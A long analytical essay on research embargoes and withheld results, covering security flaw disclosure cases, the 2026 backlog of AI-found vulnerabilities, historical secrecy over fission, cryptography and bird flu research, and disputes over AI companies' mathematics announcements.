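In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher in Belgium, found KRACK, a flaw in the standard that encrypted most Wi-Fi connections. On 15 July he told the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, about the flaw, which he planned to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that volunteers find it discouraging to write a fix and then hold it back for a month. Vanhoef agreed to let OpenBSD release the fix quietly.

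CERT/CC then began coordinating the case and told many more vendors, and publication moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, nearly seven weeks before publication. Anyone who studied the patch could have worked out the flaw while most of the world's phones and laptops were still vulnerable.

OpenBSD had permission to do this from Vanhoef, who found the flaw, so the mistake was as much his as OpenBSD's, although people often describe it as OpenBSD breaking the embargo. Vanhoef later called the permission a bad decision and said that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the end of an embargo. This is the usual sanction in computer security, and it partly penalizes OpenBSD's users, because the developers will have less time to protect them.

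KRACK also shows how an embargo can grow longer as more vendors join, because each needs time. The later disclosure date made the early patch more dangerous than it had seemed when Vanhoef agreed to it.

### Spectre and Meltdown, 2018

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of computer processors that let one program read data belonging to another. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the first of them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Nobody could replace all the processors already in use, so the makers of operating systems and browsers had to work around the flaws. Project Zero made an exception to its disclosure deadline, and the companies agreed to make the flaws public on 9 January 2018.

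Linux developers discuss their changes in public, so outsiders noticed when the developers began, late in 2017, to rush through a major change to how the kernel protects its memory. The change would slow computers down, and the developers gave no convincing reason for it. Shortly after Christmas an AMD engineer mentioned the processor design feature at fault while arguing that AMD's chips did not need the change. On 2 January the technology website The Register reported that a flaw in Intel's processors was forcing changes to Linux and Windows. By the next day a researcher had shown that the attack worked, and Google and the vendors published six days early.

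The secret had lasted 216 days, far longer than either of the other two. It came out because the defence had to be written in public, not because any one person leaked it. Some of the first fixes made computers crash or restart without warning, though six more days of secrecy would probably not have prevented that.

The longer argument was over whom Intel told early. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel told a few large customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Many smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news.

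Flaws also leak by accident. In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative appears to have sent details of several unpatched Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) notes that two of them could let an attacker take over a machine remotely. Days later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that six Linux flaws were public, including one with working attack code and no fix yet in the kernel.

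### Governments that require early notice

Intel decided which governments to tell, but since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The same rules restrict researchers from publishing before a fix is ready and forbid them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

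Other countries fear that Chinese intelligence agencies read these reports and use the flaws before anyone patches them. The Atlantic Council study *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry that receives them shares them with bodies that include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained why groups based in China had begun using more previously unknown flaws. These findings show that Chinese intelligence has access to the reports and that the increase coincided with the rules, but nobody outside China has published proof that a particular report led to a particular attack.

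The Chinese ministry punishes those who report flaws to it too late. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported Log4Shell, an extremely serious flaw in a widely used piece of free software, to its maintainers, as was normal practice elsewhere. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

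The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower, requiring a manufacturer to report a flaw only once it learns that attackers are already using it. The manufacturer must then send an early warning within 24 hours. This duty began in September 2026, 21 months after the law entered into force, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter against an earlier draft, warning that government agencies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The final law lets the national authority that receives a report delay passing it on.

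The experts had a recent example of both dangers. The US National Security Agency had kept a Windows flaw for its own use for years. In 2017 someone published the agency's stolen tool for exploiting the flaw, and within weeks attackers had used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in hospitals and businesses around the world. An embargo that includes governments therefore needs a rule about what they may do with the information before it becomes public. The Chinese rules and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply without the finder's consent, so a finder cannot insist on such a rule.

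### The backlog of 2026

All these procedures assume that people can fix flaws about as quickly as others find them, which stopped being true in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVE records published that year by 9 November, about 300 a day. The research institute Epoch AI studied the increase at 21 large software makers and attributes some of it to AI, but cautions that there may be other causes. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

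The most detailed public record comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches free software itself and keeps a ledger of the results. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws, classified the ledger's 7,349 entries as they stood on 2 November. The figures below are from Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

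| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Garrity compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, also notes that the ledger's "fixed" category is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, or 12% of the 5,087 reported to 680 projects.

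Even by the more favorable measure, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed in May that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next five and a half months, Anthropic reported about 21 more flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3, so the number waiting for a patch tripled, from roughly 1,500 to 4,460. Patches always lag behind reports, so some of this gap will close.

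Mistaken reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 to become public, 19 described no security flaw and 6 described minor ones. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so those flaws are no longer embargoed. Confidential handling takes effort, and an overloaded project will reserve it for the cases that need it most.

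Checking is also the bottleneck for Anthropic. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave a total of more than 29,000 possible flaws in October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Of the flaws Anthropic has reported since the program began, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matched another of Anthropic's own findings, but Garrity treats the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck had better evidence of rediscovery in June. Several patches in the ledger were older than Anthropic's reports, and another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

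The ledger lets outsiders hold Anthropic to its dates. It lists a hash of each finding before the maintainers hear of it, then adds the severity, and names the project only when the embargo ends. Anthropic computes the hash from the full technical report, which nobody could guess the way someone guessed the title of its lattice paper. Readers can count the undisclosed findings, see how old each one is, and later check that the published report matches its hash.

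In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws within its own 90-day limit. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will start publishing them on 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that day on, the limit falls to 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest, with longer periods where a fix requires changes to a technical standard or to software that is hard to update.

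Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are finding the same flaws sooner, but they will not help much if maintainers are slow because they are overloaded. A large vendor can hire engineers to meet a deadline, but a volunteer with 45 reports can only work through them. Anthropic tries to reduce the work by including a suggested patch where it can, and by agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports. The threat to publish is also less credible than it was for Project Zero, which carried it out 95 times in over a decade, because if Anthropic published thousands of unpatched flaws at once, attackers could exploit them.

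### Capabilities with no vendor and no patch

A software flaw is in a particular product that somebody maintains, so the finder knows whom to tell and can count a deadline from the date of the report. When an AI company discovers that its own model can help people make a weapon, it has nobody to report to, and outsiders don't know about the discovery, so they can't count days from it. An outside tester who found the capability could set the company a deadline, and the company could respond quickly by restricting the model. But if the company had already released the model's weights (the files that let anyone run a copy), it could not update those copies.

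A deadline also would not always produce a fix. Suppose the result is a weakness in a cipher that has thousands of users and no vendor. Replacing the cipher can take years. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow extra time when a fix requires changing a standard. This is sensible, but it leaves the embargo without the fixed period that made other embargoes work. Publishing after 45 days would still alert users to start switching, but it would not bring the replacement much closer right away.

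The Linux distributors' list works because its managers know who distributes Linux. They can admit those people, hold them to an embargo of at most 14 days and expect them to use the time to prepare fixes. The equivalent list for a model that gives advice on making pathogens might include companies that synthesise DNA, health agencies and several governments, which have no shared rules and little experience of keeping one another's secrets. For a model that can imitate anyone's voice on the telephone, the list would have to include everyone who answers a phone.

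## Nuclear fission, cryptography and bird flu: histories of withheld research

Scientists and officials have previously tried to withhold dangerous results when nobody could develop a fix. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret in 1939, the US government began pressing cryptographers to withhold their work in 1977, and a US advisory board recommended withholding results from two bird flu papers in 2011. All three groups had little formal power over publication, so they relied mainly on persuading researchers and editors.

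### Joliot-Curie's refusal, 1939

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron breaks up an atom, releasing more neutrons that break up more atoms. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what followed, using the participants' papers and interviews.

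In December 1938 chemists in Germany discovered that neutrons can split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

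On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie's group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding them. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to accept a majority decision, much as Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend. He asked the journal to wait.

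At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled a full plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This removed much of the reward for publishing early. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

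Joliot-Curie refused. His group thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power would come sooner. They needed money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to get if others published first. Joliot-Curie also disliked secrecy on principle and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. Above all, the group could not believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had announced the French result first. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, blames a letter that the *Physical Review* printed because it had been submitted before all the Americans joined the pact. In both accounts, Joliot-Curie believed the Americans were already publishing.

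On 7 April the French group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. After *Nature* published it, a British physicist decided to warn the government in London, and scientists in Germany wrote to two government departments about uranium. Weart concludes that publication set off official research programmes in both countries. The secret might not have lasted long in any case, since Badash, Hodes and Tiddens find in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939.

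The French faced no penalty for publishing. In March, Szilard had proposed keeping the American results private until Joliot-Curie agreed to withhold his own. Until then, Joliot-Curie would be revealing his results without seeing theirs. Columbia never tried this, because George Pegram, the physicist who had to decide for the group, concluded that secrecy was hopeless. The *Physical Review* printed the papers.

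### Breit's committee, 1940

When war began in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to act. He also suggested paying young physicists extra, since they would be giving up publications they needed for their careers. In April 1940 an admiral at the committee's meeting told the physicists they could censor themselves.

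By then Szilard had held back a paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a reactor works. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but Pegram eventually persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is speculative, because a working reactor would still have left Germany far from a bomb, but no other episode in these histories offers better evidence that withholding a single measurement mattered.

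In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not noticed the connection with fission. This was a defection in the sense used here, although neither man knew of any arrangement to withhold research.

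Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin. Breit sat on a committee of the National Research Council, a body that advises the government on science. On his own initiative, he had begun writing to journal editors to ask that they send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated each paper by post, released the harmless ones, and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, while Weart dates the letters to about the beginning of June.

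Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, without government participation. Breit's committee held the embargo, and the editors enforced its decisions. The committee set no end date, so authors had to trust that their papers would eventually appear. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but now felt that the country was practically at war.

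### What Flerov noticed

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals. According to the website Scientific Russia, he noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak published in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. According to another account, by the Soviet nuclear scientist Igor Golovin and relayed by the bookseller Ptak, the lack of any American response to this paper helped convince the Soviets that a secret programme existed. The Nuclear Museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter. Soviet intelligence also had evidence of the Western work, so the silence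 may have persuaded Flerov without much affecting Soviet policy.

Flerov's inference was sound, and it shows a weakness of embargoes that cover a whole subject. If a field produces an average of five papers a month, at random times, the chance of a month with none is e⁻⁵, or less than 1%, so even one silent month would look odd. If it produces one paper a year, 92% of months are silent. Readers of the journals could therefore notice that an active subject had vanished, as Flerov did, but not that Fermi had withheld his measurement of neutron absorption in carbon.

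The Americans were open about the censorship itself. Time magazine reported during the war that US scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. A general drop in papers could have had other causes, since many physicists had moved to radar and other war work, but the disappearance of one subject was harder to explain that way. An AI company that regularly publishes on cryptography would reveal less by withholding one paper than by ceasing to publish on the subject.

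### The NSA and the cryptographers

For decades after the war, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition from outside researchers. This changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published their paper, to warn that articles on encryption might break arms export laws.

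Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The NSA's declassified history agrees, but records that the agency was discussing using the export rules the same way. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him but couldn't go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers at an IEEE symposium that October, with the students beside him on stage (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The government took no action.

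The government had firmer powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

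Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order over a cheap voice scrambler. Readers' comments on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quote an internal account of the decision to issue it. The NSA's research and communications-security staff thought too much of the technology was already public for secrecy to help, but its operations staff wanted an order. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, chose to "err on the side of national security". The government lifted the order that October.

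Inman also tried to get a new law. The draft proposed a board that could restrict publication for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Neither Congress nor the White House wanted to give the NSA more control, so Inman was left with persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included the NSA's chief lawyer.

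The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a voluntary scheme in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The NSA would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as possible, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, both author and journal could ignore the advice. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

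By 1982 the scheme had handled about 46 papers. The NSA objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so they were probably submitting more than a quarter of their work. Wallerstein's count ends in 1982, but the scheme lasted a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

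Two objections in 46 papers may mean that the field produced few dangerous results, or that researchers with dangerous results didn't send them in. The NSA worried that researchers would hold papers back, especially a "blockbuster" paper that could do great damage. It also disliked reading papers at the same time as the journals' reviewers, because copies were already circulating by then. The NSA had seen how fast copies could spread with the RSA cipher, invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1977 the inventors offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

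Funding gave the government earlier control. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much academic research, awarded a grant to Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors. It required him to submit any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for an answer. Unlike Davida's secrecy order, this clause set a deadline, and Adleman could publish if the government missed it. MIT objected to the same terms for Ronald Rivest, another RSA inventor, and negotiated different wording.

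Inman's fears proved exaggerated. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments took up the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, and that today he would want to know how quickly researchers could get strong encryption into use. Banks and companies needed encryption to protect themselves, and a successful embargo would have delayed that protection. The researchers' motives were partly personal. Hellman recalled that during the dispute he listened to his ego instead of working out what was right, though he still thinks he would have done most of the same things.

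### Who could read the bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that he had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, working in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done something similar with a hybrid virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. *Science* was considering Fouchier's paper, and *Nature* was considering Kawaoka's.

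The US government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which deliberated for five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. Board member Arturo Casadevall was at first uneasy about redaction, but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat. The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* records.

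Nobody had worked out who would approve readers of the redacted details. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain, but sharing them with all those officials would make them difficult to keep secure. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick system for selective release. Redaction could also damage a new international agreement under which countries shared flu samples and information. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where the disease had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a decision to keep the findings from them.

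On 20 January 2012, flu researchers announced that they would suspend this kind of work for 60 days. Fouchier acknowledged in an interview that they feared governments would otherwise step in. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Controversial bird flu research to resume* (2013), the pause lasted just over a year. The researchers who had imposed it ended it in a letter that 40 of them endorsed.

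The NSABB met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, after some clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses might be as lethal as the original, and doubted that the data would be of much use in existing surveillance.

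By then the board had learned that redaction was impractical, so it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Paul Keim, its acting chair, and several others told Scientific American that they would still have preferred controlled access, so the vote does not show that twelve experts thought full publication was the best option. Some outsiders questioned the board's independence because the NIH ran it and funded both the flu studies and some board members. One member admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending the NIH, but said he had followed his conscience.

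*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, more than five months after the original advice. On 7 March the Dutch health minister had told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes Fouchier as saying he would not apply. He risked up to six years in prison if he sent the information without a permit. He eventually applied under protest and received the permit on 27 April.

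The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court over whether the government could require a licence. In 2013 a court ruled that it could. An appeal court annulled this ruling in 2015, but only because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence, which left no dispute to decide. The question of the government's power therefore remained unsettled. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the lower court should never have taken the case.

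### What made waiting possible

| Case | People who had to agree | Shared enemy | Control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Laboratories in four countries | Germany, before the war | None over the French | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Germany, during the war | Journal editors | Held |
| Cryptography review | A few dozen researchers | None they agreed on | Some grants | Almost no papers changed |
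| H5N1 redaction | Two groups, two journals | None | Journals, later Dutch export law | Months of delay |

The two attempts to withhold fission research make the best comparison, since they were only a year apart and involved many of the same people. The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but a shared enemy was not enough to make the first attempt succeed. By June 1940 the war had made the danger seem more immediate and reduced the number of people who had to agree. British, French and German scientists had already stopped publishing, so Breit needed only the cooperation of American journal editors to complete the embargo.

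The bird flu embargo involved only two research groups, but it failed because many other people had a good reason to read the papers. Breit could restrict a fission paper to a few physicists because nobody else needed it for protection. The H5N1 data were supposed to help health officials in many countries, so every restriction also kept the data from some of those officials.

Cryptography had a small group of researchers and a competent reviewer in the NSA, but the two sides disagreed about who needed protecting. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields, where governments have more papers to judge and less expertise. Like the fission laboratories, the leading AI companies are few, but they compete for customers and can publish on their own websites. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic for restraint in 2026, but because these companies pay for their own research,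 it cannot use grants to influence them as it did with cryptographers in 1980.

Timing mattered in all these cases. Fouchier had described his work at a conference before the NSABB saw the paper, and RSA's inventors had offered their report to strangers. The NSABB concluded that funders should identify dangerous research early, before a manuscript is ready. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy requiring its agencies to do so for the research they fund. Such a policy would not have stopped McMillan and Abelson from publishing, because they did not know that their result was dangerous.

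### Secrets that leave no record

Much of the evidence about these cases comes from participants. Szilard's recollections date from long after the events, and the NSA wrote its own history. None of the cases can show what would have happened if the decision had been different.

Successful secrecy leaves fewer records. Davida's protest made his secrecy order well known, but a 1980 report by the U.S. Congress found that between 4,100 and 5,100 such orders had been in force at any time over the previous two decades. Outsiders cannot tell how many of them prevented harm, suppressed something useful, or covered inventions that nobody wanted.

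Public-key cryptography itself was one such secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out its main ideas by the mid-1970s, and the agency kept them classified until 1997. The secret never leaked, but Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA found the same ideas within a few years, so the ideas were public long before GCHQ's work was.

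## Case studies: AI companies' announcements in mathematics

Mathematical results gave AI companies some of their biggest headlines of 2025 and 2026. Most of these results posed no danger, so the arguments for delaying announcements were about checking the work and sharing attention and credit fairly. People who wanted to change the timing had to rely on persuasion, as the NSA did after it failed to get a new law.

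### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested an AI model on the 2025 problems. Both models solved the first five and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Prediction markets had given an AI system about an 18% chance of winning gold by 2025, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

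| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About May | The IMO e-mails OpenAI about a version of the contest for models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets computers check them. OpenAI declines. |
| 16 July | Organisers meet the companies that are cooperating with them, which agree to announce nothing before 28 July. |
| 19 July, about 6 p.m. in Queensland, the host state (1 a.m. in California) | OpenAI announces its result. |
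| 21 July | Google DeepMind announces its result. |
| 28 July | Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, announces its result. |

The account of the 16 July meeting comes from Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, who posted it on social media. In his account, the embargo ended on a set date. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described two conditions instead. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Hassabis as saying that the IMO's board had asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Both men describe requests and conversations, and neither quotes a written agreement.

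In a third version, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had spoken to one IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had asked it to wait longer. OpenAI had not been at the 16 July meeting. Samin quoted an unnamed person involved who expected that the organisers would have included OpenAI if it had asked to cooperate.

People also disagreed about whether OpenAI had waited even for the ceremony. In one widely repeated story, which a commenter had heard from a friend, OpenAI announced before the ceremony. Other accounts put the announcement after the ceremony but before the closing party. Brown's version is more credible than the friend's, because he took part in the conversation and gave a time that hundreds of people in Queensland could have contradicted. If Brown is right, OpenAI kept the only promise it had made, but it still defected in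 the sense used here, because it published nine days before the date its rivals had accepted.

The organisers therefore seem to have asked OpenAI to wait a few hours and the other companies to wait more than a week. A single written notice to every company known to be working on the problems would have removed this ambiguity. OpenAI could have ignored the notice, but it couldn't then have said that nobody had asked it to wait. A coordinator, one of the mathematicians who mark the students' work, said colleagues generally felt that OpenAI's timing was "rude and inappropriate".

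DeepMind announced a week before the agreed date, and Hassabis said the IMO had given it permission. OpenAI's announcement was probably the reason, since journals also tend to release a paper to everyone after one outlet has published, but Hassabis did not say so. Before DeepMind announced, a rumour spread that it was waiting for Google's public relations staff to approve the news. Willison repeated the rumour as unconfirmed, then corrected it after reading Hassabis's explanation.

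DeepMind lost the first headlines by waiting, but in return the IMO's coordinators graded its proofs and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its own. The IMO could use official grading to enforce embargoes, as journals use advance access, by refusing to grade a company that had broken an earlier one. This threat would have had no effect on OpenAI, which had found its own graders and still received most of the attention.

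Another problem with companies testing themselves, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out, is that a team that does badly can withdraw without anyone learning that it took part. Tao declined to comment on any company's result unless the company had disclosed its methods before the contest. Prospective registration in medicine follows the same principle. Official entry to the IMO partly addresses the problem, since the organisers at least know which companies have entered.

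### Navier–Stokes and the rumour that started a race

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can blow up, reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

OpenAI had found the proof only days before. It began training the model on 28 August, according to its post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* from later in September. The Next Web dates the start of work on the problem to 1 September and reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the result in 88 hours. If they worked without a break from that day, they finished on 4 or 5 September, three or four days before OpenAI announced the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes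 proof* reports that translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the effort began after the company heard rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumours apparently didn't include a method, but they gave OpenAI a reason to use a lot of computing power. If a rumour and four days of work are enough for a competitor to match a major result, an embargo on one may last less than a week once people outside the laboratory start talking about it.

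The rumoured work was by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who is employed by Anthropic. According to Quanta Magazine, they had resolved several closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI contacted Buckmaster before it announced anything. By Buckmaster's account, he suggested talking the following week, but OpenAI asked on Friday 4 September whether he could meet that day, and on Sunday whether he could meet at any point that day. Buckmaster and OpenAI spoke twice on Sunday, without Alpöge, and Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had a proof.

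In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time as Buckmaster and Alpöge and to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. No joint announcement followed. On the night of 7 September, Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. OpenAI announced its own result the next day, Scientific American reported.

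Shared credit weakens the reason to rush. But OpenAI made its offer when it already had a finished proof and could publish regardless of what the pair decided, and the pair had about a day to consider it. They also had reason to distrust the company, whose products they had been using for their research. Laboratories would find it much easier to agree before any of them had solved the problem.

Buckmaster wanted to know whether the pair's work had helped OpenAI's model. He said that OpenAI had assured him the model did not look up users' data, but that the company did not answer when he asked about training. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he told reporters, according to Smithsonian Magazine. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. At first it said that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's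 use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

Everyone who has described these events has something at stake, and Alpöge works for OpenAI's main rival, so the most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. Altman admitted that OpenAI was following a rumour, and Buckmaster declined to accuse OpenAI of using his data. These statements support the view that OpenAI knew a rival had found something and went looking for it, but they do not show that it copied anything. OpenAI says the two sets of proofs differ significantly. Other mathematicians can check this because both sets are public, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what data the model was trained on.

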